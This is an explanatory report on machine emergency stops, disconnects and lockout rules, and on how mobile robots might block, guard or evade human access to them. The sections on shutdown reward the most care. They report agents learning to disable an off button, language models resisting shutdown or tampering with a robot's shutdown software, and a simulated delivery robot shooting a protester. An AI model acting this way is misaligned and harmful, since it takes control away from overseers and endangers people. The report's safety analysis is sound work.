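# Robots Obstructing Human Access to Emergency Stops and Power Disconnects

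## Emergency stops, power disconnects and the people who must reach them

An emergency stop is a control that halts a machine with a single human action and stays in effect until someone resets it by hand. Most people know it as a red mushroom-shaped button on a yellow background, but it can also be a rope, a bar or a foot pedal. People can also use breakers and disconnect switches to separate a machine from its source of electricity. None of these devices helps a person who cannot reach it. On a fixed machine such as a press or a lathe, access to the button depends on where the designer put it. If the machine is a mobile robot, access also depends on where the robot is and what it does when someone walks towards the button.

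The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the general rules for emergency stops in ISO 13850. The current edition, *Safety of machinery* (2015), applies to all machines except hand-held or hand-operated ones and those where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. It has been under periodic review since October 2025.

A welding cell in a car-parts factory can illustrate the rules. A robot arm, bolted to the floor, welds brackets inside a fence. A worker loads parts through an opening in the fence covered by a light curtain, a row of beams that detects anything passing through. Maintenance staff enter by a gate with a switch on it. There are red emergency stop buttons beside the gate, on the operator's panel outside the fence, and on the teach pendant, the portable control that a programmer carries into the cell. A large rotary switch on a control cabinet a few metres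 away disconnects the cell from the mains.

### What happens when someone presses the button

If the arm starts dragging a part off its fixture and the worker hits the button on the panel, the button's stem forces a pair of electrical contacts apart. The first edition of the standard, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996), gives the example of a contact that opens as the direct result of the button's movement, through rigid parts and without depending on a spring. A touchscreen button therefore does not qualify. Engineers from the sensor maker Sick point out in Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024) that a touchscreen cannot force a contact open, and that it may lose power or be reprogrammed.

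The same movement latches the button down. The 1996 edition prohibited any device that could latch without sending the stop command, and if the device fails, sending the command takes priority over latching.

The open contact signals the safety controller, which operates the contactors (heavy-duty switches that supply power to the motors), valves and brakes. ISO requires the emergency stop to override all other functions, including the welding program, in every operating mode, provided it does not interfere with other protective functions such as freeing a trapped person.

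An emergency stop can then end motion in two ways, and the machine's risk assessment determines which one is used. A category 0 stop removes power from the motors at once. According to the *Glossary* from Universal Robots, a maker of factory arms, every joint then brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may swing off its programmed path. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the arm brakes along its path, then removes it once the arm is standing still. Control Design's *What is an emergency stop?* (2023) explains that a heavy spinning load stops sooner under electrical or mechanical braking than if the power is cut and it coasts down, but that an unstable load may topple if it stops too abruptly. The choice is harder for a two-legged robot, which falls over when it loses power. A category 2 stop brakes the machine but leaves the power on, so it can't be used as an emergency stop, which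 must end with the power removed.

The arm must now stay still until a person decides to restart it. *ISO13850*, from the switch manufacturer IDEC, reproduces the clauses requiring the machine's instructions to tell users to inspect it for the cause of the stop before they release the button. Twisting or pulling the button out permits a restart, but starting the arm takes a separate, deliberate command. Under the 1996 text, if two people have pressed two buttons, someone must reset both before the arm can restart.

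### Protective stops, disconnects and lockout

If the worker had put a hand through the loading opening while the arm was welding, the light curtain would have stopped the arm without anyone pressing anything. A stop triggered by a sensor is called a protective stop. It is easy to confuse with an emergency stop because the arm may behave in much the same way. The European Commission's guidance *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2014) states that light curtains, pressure mats and laser scanners are protective devices, and that the emergency stop comes in addition to them.

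A protective stop may also end automatically, whereas an emergency stop never releases itself. *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a manual from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, describes a monitored standstill (a category 2 stop) in which the motors stay powered and the robot resumes by itself once its sensors confirm that everyone has left.

ISO's *Robotics*, the robot-cell standard of February 2025, has separate clauses for emergency stops and protective stops. According to a summary by the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions, both are mandatory, but the default reliability grade is performance level c for the emergency stop and the stricter level d for the protective stop, which works without a human. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* also requires both, as a company rule, with a protective stop and an independent emergency stop for every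 robot system, pendant or cell.

Pressing the red emergency stop button cuts power to the motors, but mains voltage remains inside the cabinet. The supply disconnect, the rotary switch on the cabinet, separates the whole cell from its electricity. In American law, OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* defines an energy isolating device as one that physically prevents the release of energy, such as a hand-operated circuit breaker or a disconnect switch, and expressly excludes push buttons.

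Maintenance staff use that switch for lockout. Before climbing into the welding cell to replace a cable, a worker shuts the cell down in the ordinary way, opens the disconnect, fixes a personal lock to it in the off position, releases any stored energy, such as compressed air, and checks that the cell is de-energized. The lock is meant to prevent accidents like one OSHA describes, in which a worker was servicing an assembly robot when a colleague accidentally tripped the power switch, and the arm struck the worker's hand. Pressing the emergency stop does not replace lockout, and ISO notes that the function does not count as a measure against unexpected start-up. OSHA's *Robotics* states that the agency has no standards specific to the robotics industry, so the general lockout rule applies.

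The European Commission says a supply disconnect may double as an emergency stop if the operator can readily reach it, it is a type built to interrupt running motors, and it is red (on yellow, where there is a background). The Commission regards this as an exception and prefers a normal emergency stop wherever one is possible.

### Why the button is only a backup

ISO classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it in place of guards and other safety functions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, likewise requires emergency stops to be a backup to other safeguards and not a substitute for them. The reason is that a person has to operate the device, usually in reaction to something that has already gone wrong, so it "neither detects nor prevents exposure to a hazard", in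 the words of the American standard ANSI B11.19, quoted by Control Design. OSHA therefore says that complementary measures should not be the main way of reducing any risk that starts out at medium or above.

An emergency stop button helps only after a person notices the trouble, decides to act, reaches the button and presses it. The 1996 ISO edition shows this as a timeline that starts when a person becomes aware that a stop is necessary and later reaches the moment when the stop begins, and the machine keeps running between those two points. If the nearest button is eight metres away and the worker covers two metres a second, reaching it takes four seconds. In that time, even an arm held to 250 millimetres a second, the speed limit while a programmer is teaching it, travels a metre, and at production speed it travels much further.

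Many of the detailed rules can be read as attempts to shorten this sequence. ISO asks designers to ensure that nobody has to consider the consequences before pressing the button. IDEC explains the advice against printing words on the button by noting that a worker who cannot read them may hesitate. A single movement of the palm is enough to operate the button.

### Getting to the button

Most of the rules about reaching an emergency stop concern its placement. In the clauses that IDEC quotes, the standard requires a stop at every operator control station, unless the risk assessment shows that it is unnecessary, and at other places the assessment identifies, such as entrances, exits and loading zones. The devices must be "directly accessible" to the operator and anyone else who could need them, and safe for those people to use. Hand-operated stops should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above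 the floor or platform. Where a stop is on a detachable or wireless pendant, at least one other must remain permanently available on the machine, because the pendant may be unplugged or stored elsewhere.

The standard does consider minor obstructions, such as the collar that designers sometimes fit round the button to prevent accidental presses. The European Commission says the collar must not impair access. In the 2015 edition, the preferred way to prevent accidental presses is through the button's location, for example by keeping it away from busy routes. This can make access slightly harder, since a button in a quiet corner is further from the people who may need it. Control Design adds that operators should not have to get round obstacles to reach a stop. Electrical panels have their own clearance rules.

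People also need to reach the right button, because each emergency stop halts only the machines, or parts of a machine, within its span of control. The ISO default is the whole machine. Designers may divide a large installation into several spans if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production needlessly. When setting the boundaries, they consider the layout, what people can see, hear or smell from each position, and who is exposed to which hazards. The spans must be clearly identifiable, and pressing a stop in one must not prevent anyone from triggering a stop in another.

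In the factory, the panel button might halt the arm and the turntable that holds the brackets but leave the neighbouring cell running. That is sensible, but a worker who cannot reach the panel cannot stop the arm with the neighbouring cell's button a few steps away. A mobile robot that brings a tray of parts to the fence might not respond to either button. ISO's robot-cell standard does not cover the mobility of robots on mobile platforms or places open to the public.

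### A machine that does not mind being stopped

These rules all assume that a machine may break or be badly programmed, but will not respond to a person going to press its stop button. Nobody had much reason to write this assumption down.

The European Union's regulation requires control systems to stay safe through hardware faults, errors in their logic, foreseeable human mistakes and "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". This list includes sabotage but not the machine's own behaviour towards a person approaching the stop. The regulation also provides that nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once the command has been given, but this does not help a person who is still trying to give it.

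The gap is narrower than this suggests. The regulation requires emergency stops to be "quickly accessible", and the control system of a machine with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. A robot that left its work to stand in front of a breaker would presumably breach that requirement. But the duty falls on the manufacturer at the design stage, and if the design fails, no second rule covers what happens between the robot and the person.

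Once someone presses a well-designed emergency stop, software can do almost nothing to prevent the stop, because the contact is open, the latch holds, and the command overrides all others. If a machine were going to interfere, it could do so more easily before then, while the person is still on the way to the button.

### Denial of access

Denial of access means keeping a person from reaching a working stop. A cut wire or a corrupted safety controller is a different problem, because it makes the stop itself fail. Denial of access takes three forms.

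Blocking means occupying the space a person needs to use an emergency stop, whether intentionally or not. For example, a delivery robot with a flat battery stops against a welding cell's operator panel, and the worker cannot reach the button.

A robot guards a stop when it moves in response to a person to keep them from reaching it. For example, a technician walks toward the control cabinet and a mobile robot moves into the way. The technician tries the other side, and the robot moves across to block them again. A robot that is merely parked in a bad place is not guarding, because it is not responding to the person.

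A robot can obstruct a shutdown by moving away, which puts the stop out of a person's reach or the machine beyond the stop's effect. For example, a cart with an emergency stop on its rear panel might drive off faster than the person behind it can run, or a robot might unplug itself and continue on its battery, so that opening the wall disconnect no longer stops it.

How worried anyone should be about this depends on an argument with four premises:

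1. A machine has a reason, a fault or an instruction that leads it to interfere.
2. It is physically able to interfere.
3. Every stop that people could use lies within its reach.
4. It keeps running unless someone acts.

Therefore people may be unable to stop it in time.

A navigation fault or a malicious operator's order is enough to satisfy the first premise, even if the robot has no goal of self-preservation. The third premise is much harder to satisfy, because it fails if there is even one usable stop beyond the robot's reach. The conclusion is about time, so a robot that delays someone for five seconds may meet it if the harm takes four seconds.

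The argument needs all four premises, and it fails in the welding cell. However faulty or hostile the arm is, the second and third premises are false because it is bolted down behind a fence, with the panel and the cabinet on the other side. The fourth is only partly true, since opening the gate stops the arm even if nobody reaches a button. If the arm were on wheels and there were no fence, the second premise would be plausible, and the third would depend on where the other stops are and who is standing next to them.

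## Whether a machine would have a reason to keep people from its stop

The welding arm could not keep anyone from its stop, however it was programmed. A mobile robot might be able to, so premise 1 concerns whether anything would lead it to try. The usual argument is that a robot can't finish its task once someone has switched it off, or as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A program that selects whichever actions best serve the task may therefore select one that keeps the robot running, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself.

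Writers on this subject often say that a robot "prefers" something, meaning that its program ranks outcomes and picks the action it predicts will lead to the higher-ranked one. The argument doesn't depend on the robot feeling anything.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) models this argument as a game between a robot and a human who can press its off switch. The robot moves first. It can take the action it is considering in a way that bypasses the human, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or tell the human its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or presses the switch. The first option covers any means of keeping the human from the switch, so parking in front of the button is the same move as disabling it.

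The robot aims to benefit the human but doesn't know exactly what would. Suppose it works in a warehouse and is about to pull a pallet from a rack. It estimates a 60% chance that this helps, worth +10, and a 40% chance that it brings down the pallet above, worth −20. The human can see which will happen.

- Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a rational human allows the pull if it helps and presses the switch if it doesn't.

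Waiting is better because the human's decision gives the robot information it lacks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) worked out the value to a robot of waiting for a human's decision, whatever the robot believes and however often the human errs. The value of waiting is the value of the good actions the human allows, minus the damage from the bad ones the human allows by mistake. The table applies this to the pallet, for a human who is as likely to block a good action as to allow a bad one.

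| Robot's estimate that the pull helps | Going ahead | Switching off | Waiting for a faultless human | Human error rate above which waiting is no longer best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is 60% sure its action is right should still wait for a person who is wrong four times in ten. At 99%, it does better to bypass anyone who is wrong more than about one time in fifty. People would sometimes want it to do so. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

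Emergency stops are an awkward case for the game because ISO wants people to press the button without having to consider the consequences, so they will press it early and sometimes raise false alarms. If the robot that is 90% sure works with someone who stops every dangerous pull but also three in ten harmless ones, waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3, while going ahead is worth 7. On these numbers, the robot should bypass the worker, even though the worker is using the stop as the standard intends. A more realistic value for the accident reverses the result. If a falling pallet counts as −200, going ahead is worth −11. The robot's doubt therefore protects the worker only if its designers also assigned a large enough penalty to the possible harm.

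The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops that assumption and gives the machine private information, such as a camera view that nobody else has. Even a machine that serves a perfectly rational human then sometimes does best by avoiding shutdown. Letting the two communicate a little can make the machine defer less. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. They noted that if the robot had another source, it might do better to disable the switch first, learn what it needs and then decide.

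A robot with no idea what people value can't choose a useful action to propose, so designers can't simply make it as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justifies makes the robot less useful.

### When blocking pays

A robot that is certain of its goal learns nothing about the value of its work from a human's decision to press the switch. To such a robot, the press is like a power cut, which stops the work for reasons unrelated to its value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that letting the human decide whether to switch it off is this robot's best choice only if the human never errs.

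They let the robot bypass the human for free, and left the effect of a cost to future work. Adding one gives a simple condition. Let V be the value that the robot would lose if someone stopped it, p the chance that someone presses the button if the robot does nothing, and c the cost of blocking, in time, energy or neglected work. Leaving the way clear is worth (1 − p) × V. Blocking, if it always works, is worth V − c. Blocking therefore pays when

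p × V > c

Suppose a robot scores 10 points if it finishes its task and 0 if someone presses the stop first, and there is a 30% chance of a press. Blocking the stop prevents the press but takes 1 point off the score. The robot's expected score is 9 if it blocks the stop and 7 if it doesn't, so it has a reason to block.

Small changes can reverse this result. If the chance of a press is only 5%, the left side falls to 0.5 and the robot should get on with its job. If blocking only lowers the chance of a press from 30% to 25%, the robot gains 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, again less than the cost. V can also be small, because an emergency stop is often only a pause. If a worker resets the button after ten minutes, the robot has lost ten minutes of work, and driving across the hall to guard the button could take almost as long. The condition will usually fail for an ordinary delivery robot. It is more likely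 to hold when a robot has a long or valuable task ahead of it, a press is likely, and the button is close by.

It is not yet known how many robots will be certain of their goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which treats human override as a disadvantage to any agent with a settled goal, calls the off-switch game the strongest reply to its argument, but conjectures that most agents will have settled goals in practice. It also describes a rival view from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that training which rewards deference and penalises avoiding shutdown may produce machines that stably accept correction. On that view, the problem remains only where the training fails to carry over to new situations, which a robot in an unfamiliar building would often face.

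### What Thornley's theorems add

The condition above assumes that the robot calculates expected values. In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about a wider class of agents, which need only rank outcomes consistently.

The first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. If the agent ranks staying on above shutting down, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it ranks shutting down higher, it will try to cause one. This sounds obvious, but the proof uses six conditions:

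- the agent's ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is available;
- the ranking is transitive, so an agent that ranks A above B and B above C also ranks A above C;
- the agent looks at least one step ahead;
- it ranks a higher chance of a better outcome above a lower chance;
- it is indifferent to shifts of probability between outcomes that it ranks equally;
- it is indifferent to tampering with the button as such, and ranks only what follows from it.

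An agent might escape the first theorem by having no preference about shutdown, but the second theorem makes that difficult. Thornley imagines an agent that collects facts and ranks more facts above fewer. It can shut down early or late with zero to five facts, so there are 36 ways to pair an early shutdown with a late one. The agent can be neutral between the two outcomes in at most six of those pairs. For instance, if it is neutral between three facts with an early shutdown and two facts with a late one, it must rank three facts with a late shutdown above three with an early one. For this theorem, Thornley also assumes completeness, meaning that the agent can compare any two outcomes, and he is exploring whether designers could train agents that lack it.

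The third theorem concerns how much an agent will give up to prevent a shutdown. An agent patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 facts at the next step will, under the theorem's assumptions, also give up those 50 facts to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101. A more patient agent will give up more. This is the same trade as in the condition for blocking, and it is a problem for anyone relying on c to be large, because patience also makes a robot useful for long jobs.

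Designers would most naturally try to break the assumption that the agent is indifferent to tampering. Thornley considers training an agent in a setting where it can block a person's access to the button, and giving it a lower reward whenever it does. After enough rounds, the agent stops blocking access. But nobody can tell whether it has acquired a general aversion to interfering with shutdown or has only learned not to stand in front of that button. Even a general aversion might be too weak to prevent interference when much more is at stake than in training. Thornley concludes that such training can be at most part of the solution. That seems right if the goal is a proof of safety, but a robot maker who only wants to make blocking rare would still gain a good deal from it.

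In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad is less convinced by the case for expecting resistance. He points out that a machine may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that staying on may serve one of them while harming another. He also distinguishes conditional from unconditional preferences, using the example of his dog, which picks up something foul on a walk and would rather eat it, but drops it when he asks.

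A robot could stop every time someone presses the button and still have a reason to keep people away from it, because it might prefer a day without presses to a day with one. Thornley lists shutting down when someone presses the button and not trying to prevent the press as separate requirements, and a robot that denies access violates only the second.

### The button in the grid world

In *Enter the Matrix*, Riedl and Harrison (2017) turned the argument into a small computer experiment. They put a learning agent in a grid world, a flat map on which it moved one square at a time. The agent earned 10 points for each time step on a goal square and lost 1 point for each step anywhere else. A simulated human walked a fixed route around the map and sometimes touched a red button, which let the human steer the agent away from the goal for a while. The agent could disable the button by going to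 the button's square and choosing a "disable" action. Riedl and Harrison trained the agent over 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps each.

| What happened in training and afterwards | Points in a trial | Did the agent disable the button? |
|---|---|---|
| The human never used the button | 9,967 | No |
| The human began using it only after training | 5,655 | No |
| The human used it during training | 9,945 | Yes |

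By disabling the button, the agent gained far more points than it lost. The score of 9,967 corresponds to three steps of walking and 997 on the goal. The agent that disabled the button spent two more steps off the goal and scored only 22 points fewer. It avoided the interruptions that lowered the score of the agent in the middle row by 4,312 points. In the terms used above, c was 22 and p × V was in the thousands.

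The agent tried actions at random and kept those that led to more points, without being told what the button was for. Riedl and Harrison describe how a robot could learn to block access to a button in the same way. During training, the robot happens to make a move that keeps people from the button. Nobody can interrupt that trial, so it runs longer and earns more, and the robot then favours moves that block access. Hiding the button from the robot's sensors wouldn't prevent this, because the robot can learn that locking a door leads to longer trials without detecting what is behind it.

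Safe interruptibility, a proposed remedy, came a year before the experiment and helped prompt it. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) defined an agent as safely interruptible if it learns neither to prevent interruptions nor to seek them. They proved that some learning methods, including Q-learning, already have this property. Q-learning estimates how much reward each action would bring if the agent behaved as well as possible from then on. When a human takes over, the forced moves don't lower that estimate, because they weren't the best moves available. Sarsa, another common method, needs a small modification because it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including during interruptions.

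It is puzzling that the agent that disabled the button in the grid world was a Q-learner. This is probably because the two papers model an interruption differently. Orseau and Armstrong treat it as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, which the learning method can disregard. In the grid world, the agent was moved off the goal whatever it did, so it learned to treat the loss as part of its environment. Either model could apply to a robot that someone stops and wheels into a corner, depending on how its engineers record the event. Riedl and Harrison add that the modified learning method works only if one of its settings changes slowly enough, and that engineers have to find the right pace by trial and error.

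Riedl and Harrison's own solution hid the interruption from the agent. When the human pressed the modified button, the agent's software switched to a simulation in which it kept standing on the goal and collecting points while the human steered its real body. The agent scored the full 9,967 and left the button alone, although its body spent 263 steps away from the goal. But when they gave control back abruptly, moved the button and changed the rewards slightly, the agent disabled the button every time. They offer no guarantee for an agent that can inspect its own code.

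All this applies to a machine that keeps learning while people interrupt it. A robot that finishes training before anyone uses its stop is like the agent in the middle row, which did nothing to avoid the loss. But many newer robots run on large language models, which already contain general knowledge of what shutdown buttons do, so the comparison is less reassuring than it would be if robots learned only from their own rewards.

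### The robot dog

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, tried this with a physical robot. In its paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model controlled a four-legged robot and was instructed to patrol a room. The model received pictures from the robot's camera and sent back movement commands. Pressing a big red button in the room, labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN", would shut the robot down at its next action. In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials, the model acted to prevent the shutdown after the camera showed a person pressing the button. Explicitly instructing the model to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

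The behaviour occurred in three of the ten physical trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%, so the physical result agrees with the simulated one but adds little precision. The physical trials do show that the behaviour can occur with a real robot, person and button.

Palisade Research reported interference with software. The person had already pressed the button, and the robot did not physically block them. This was an attempt to make the stop fail, not to deny access to it. It also depended on a weakness that a proper emergency stop shouldn't have, since the press took effect only at the robot's next action and relied on software that the model could alter.

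So the experiment supports premise 1 but provides no evidence about the other premises. The trials did not test whether the model would have moved the dog into the person's path if it had been unable to change the software.

### Resistance or unclear instructions

Palisade's work with the dog followed a larger set of tests on computers. Thorstad summarises the version published in 2026 by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer later problems. Three of the most capable models of the time, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were told to comply with shutdown, GPT-5 resisted in 0% of runs and o3 in 2%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. When the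 researchers told Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction, it still resisted in 2% of runs.

One objection to Palisade's test is that the models had received two conflicting orders and hadn't been told which took priority. Google DeepMind's interpretability team rebuilt the test in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and ran it on the company's own model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, which was a stricter measure than Palisade's.

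| What the team told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance word about shutdown) | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying with shutdown comes before everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after the wipe | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

Each figure comes from about 1,000 runs. The clarified instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, another OpenAI model, in 500 runs each. The fourth row matters most, because a drive for self-preservation would most likely have appeared there. Guesses that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle appeared in Gemini's written reasoning in 33% of the non-compliant runs without advance warning and in 89% of the few non-compliant runs that remained after a warning.

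A participant in a one-week project for the training organisation BlueDot independently checked part of this, using Palisade's code and o4-mini. The model resisted shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs with the original instructions and in none with the clarified ones. With only 100 runs, the true rate under the clarified instructions could still be as high as about 3%.

Google DeepMind concludes that the test shows a risk of accidents caused by unclear instructions and gives little evidence of a model pursuing an agenda of its own. The team found that its wording worked better than Palisade's attempts at clear instructions, but doesn't claim that it would work everywhere. A reader commenting on the post objected that ambiguity doesn't explain away the result, because a model that avoids shutdown so that it can finish its task is doing what the theory predicts, and an explicit order only outweighs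 that reasoning temporarily. A member of the team replied that he would worry much more about goals that a model carries from one situation to the next than about a goal that a user gave it and can qualify with a sentence.

This dispute matters less than it may seem for access to an emergency stop, because a worker trying to reach the panel is no safer if the robot in the way has misjudged the priority of its instructions. The ambiguity explanation does suggest a simple remedy, which is to tell the robot clearly that stopping comes first, and there is strong evidence that this helps. But the instruction only made the robot dog's behaviour rarer and did not end it. An instruction to allow shutdown also may not cover keeping out of the way of someone who hasn't pressed anything yet.

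Thorstad gives four reasons for caution about the maths test. One is that the test involved no catastrophe. This makes it a weaker basis for predicting one, but matters little to the modest claim that a warehouse robot might sometimes interfere with a stop. His other three reasons are more relevant here: the evidence came from one study of one task, most of the persistent resistance came from a single model, and clearer instructions weakened the effect.

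More recent tests are broader and find lower rates of non-compliance. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recorded sessions of AI agents working on programming tasks, and gave the models a way to check that each request came from an authorised operator. Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the overall rate of non-compliance was between 0.8% and 3.6%, depending on the kind of session. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the openly available model Qwen 3.8 27B in one setting. Some models confirmed that a request was genuine but kept working, often on the ground that the task was unfinished. Kimi K3, told to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

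Being able to verify a request's authority made a large difference. When Biyani and colleagues sent the requests as plain text that the models could not verify, Qwen's rate in that setting rose from 11.7% to 47.5%, and that of Anthropic's Fable 5 from 0% to 23%. Some doubt is useful, because several of the most obedient models also stopped for fake requests hidden in the files they were reading. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 26 of 32 cases. But verification is a poor fit for emergency stops, because anyone in danger may press one, including a visitor the robot has never seen. A machine that had learned to distrust unverified stop requests would be poorly suited to a factory floor.

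In these tests a model could comply, refuse, delay or keep working, but there was no person for it to obstruct. *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) describes a simulation from the end of November 2026 that is closer to the physical case, although it had no stop button. Language models drove an armed delivery robot, and a protester blocked the warehouse entrance. GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and continued the delivery. Three newer models, Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Astra 6.2, never shot anyone. A model that treats a person as an obstacle to its task has the kind of reason that premise 1 describes, even if nobody is trying to switch the robot off. The difference between the models suggests that this behaviour depends heavily on the model, and that a buyer can't infer one robot's behaviour from another's.

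### Causes that need no motive

A robot can also block a stop when it gains nothing by staying on, and training a model to accept shutdown does nothing to prevent this. The simplest case is a fault, such as a failed sensor that halts a robot in front of a panel.

A badly specified task can be worse, because it can make a robot respond to people. Suppose a security robot has orders to keep visitors out of an electrical room, and the supply disconnect is on the wall inside. When a visitor sees smoke and runs for the switch, the robot moves into the doorway. Its program doesn't mention the disconnect, and it would do the same for any room it had been told to guard. Safety rules can also keep people from a stop. A robot that keeps a fixed distance from people will back away from someone reaching for a stop button on its body.

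Finally, people can direct a robot to keep others from its stop. A model's own refusal is a weak safeguard against this, since language models driving a robot arm did not refuse most of the harmful tasks described in ČT24's *„Probodni, co není chleba.“ AI vícekrát poslechła, robot „útočil“ na panenku*.

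## Robots standing in the way, and rules for keeping access clear

A robot can block an emergency stop just by coming to rest in the wrong place. In most cases, the robot has already stopped moving and is harmless in itself. The danger comes from another machine that is still running, such as a welding arm, or from a live circuit whose breaker is behind the robot.

### The clear space in front of a panel

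Safety law required clear access to electrical equipment long before mobile robots, because people leave boxes in front of breakers. For equipment that runs at 600 volts or less, American law requires a clear working space at least 3 feet (0.9 metres) deep and at least 30 inches (0.76 metres) wide, or as wide as the equipment if that is more. The Office of Compliance, which inspected workplaces for the US Congress, explains that people need quick access to breakers because shutting off the power may be the only safe way to end an electric shock.

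The depth is measured from the live parts, or from the front of the cabinet that encloses them. It gives an electrician room to work on live equipment without backing into the wall behind. Training material from NOAA, the US oceanic and atmospheric agency, counts concrete, brick and tile walls as grounded, so a person touching such a wall and a live part at the same time could complete a circuit. The width lets the electrician stand squarely in front of the equipment. *Electrical Safety* (2016), a one-page guide from West Virginia University, adds that cabinet doors must be able to open at least 90 degrees.

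The Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 29 CFR 1910.303* prohibits using this space for storage. OSHA interpreted this broadly in a 1999 reply to an enquiry, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller. It told employers to keep the space clear at all times and ruled out even "intermittent/incidental storage of nonpermanent equipment". That would cover a parked robot, and probably one that breaks down in front of a panel and stays there, although it isn't stored there in the ordinary sense.

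The rule applies to electrical equipment, so it protects the disconnect on the welding cell's cabinet but not the emergency stop button on the operator's panel, which depends on ISO's more general requirement for direct access. It also requires little of the route to the cabinet beyond at least one adequate entrance to the working space. A robot stuck in the corridor outside could block everyone from reaching the cabinet while leaving the floor in front of it clear.

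Employers often break the rule even when no robots are involved. J. J. Keller's *Top 5 electrical safety violations in general industry* (2026) ranks such violations second for fiscal 2025, and gives carts and boxes in front of panels as typical examples. *Hint*, in the trade magazine EC&M, describes appliances that fill an electrical room and block access to its breakers, which the magazine calls "an all too common problem".

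Published counts of OSHA citations are less precise because they cover the whole section of the regulations that contains the clear-space rule. ISHN's *Electrical hazards are everywhere* gives 2,044 citations from 1,543 inspections in fiscal 2015. In a later list from J. J. Keller, the section ranks third among the standards OSHA cited most in warehousing. Blocked panels account for only part of those figures, because the section also covers wrongly installed equipment and missing labels. But inspectors cite only what they see on the day, so they would usually miss a robot that blocks a panel for ten minutes.

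### Why a robot stops there

A mobile robot, unlike a cart, can end up in front of a panel without anyone choosing the spot. How to get it moving again depends on why it stopped.

| Why the robot stopped | What gets it moving again |
|---|---|
| Its battery is flat | Someone charges it or tows it away |
| It has lost its position on the map | It recognises its surroundings, or someone corrects its position |
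| Its sensors detect a person too close, causing a protective stop | The person moves away |
| Something is in its path | Someone removes the obstacle, or the robot finds another route |
| It is waiting for a remote operator's answer | The operator replies |

Flat batteries can affect many machines at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) describes dozens of Waymo driverless taxis stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power, and crews had to tow them.

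Many robots find their position by comparing a laser scan with a stored map, so they can lose track of it when their surroundings change. According to the trade site IoT Insider, this method works less well once more than 80% of the features have changed, as can happen on a loading dock where people constantly move pallets. The site also says that automated guided vehicles follow a fixed path and wait at an obstacle until someone clears it, while autonomous mobile robots can drive round it. A guided vehicle whose path runs past a panel is therefore more likely to stay in front of it, although the fixed path also makes this easier to foresee.

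A robot's protective stop can block a worker's access to an emergency stop. Suppose a robot halts in front of the welding cell's panel because a worker has come too close. The worker wants to get past it to the emergency stop button, but the robot's safety function, working correctly, holds it there until the worker steps back.

### Why it can be hard to move

*Automated Guided Vehicle Systems (AGVS)* (2020), from California's Office of Statewide Health Planning and Development, describes robotic hospital transport carts that are typically 36 inches wide and can weigh more than 1,000 pounds (about 450 kilograms) when loaded. One of these carts could cover the whole width of a 30-inch clear space.

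If the cart's wheels turn freely, a push of perhaps 20 or 30 pounds might start it rolling across a smooth floor. If the wheels are locked, the tyres have to slide, which takes a push of about 500 pounds, assuming friction equals half the cart's weight. That is far more than one person can manage.

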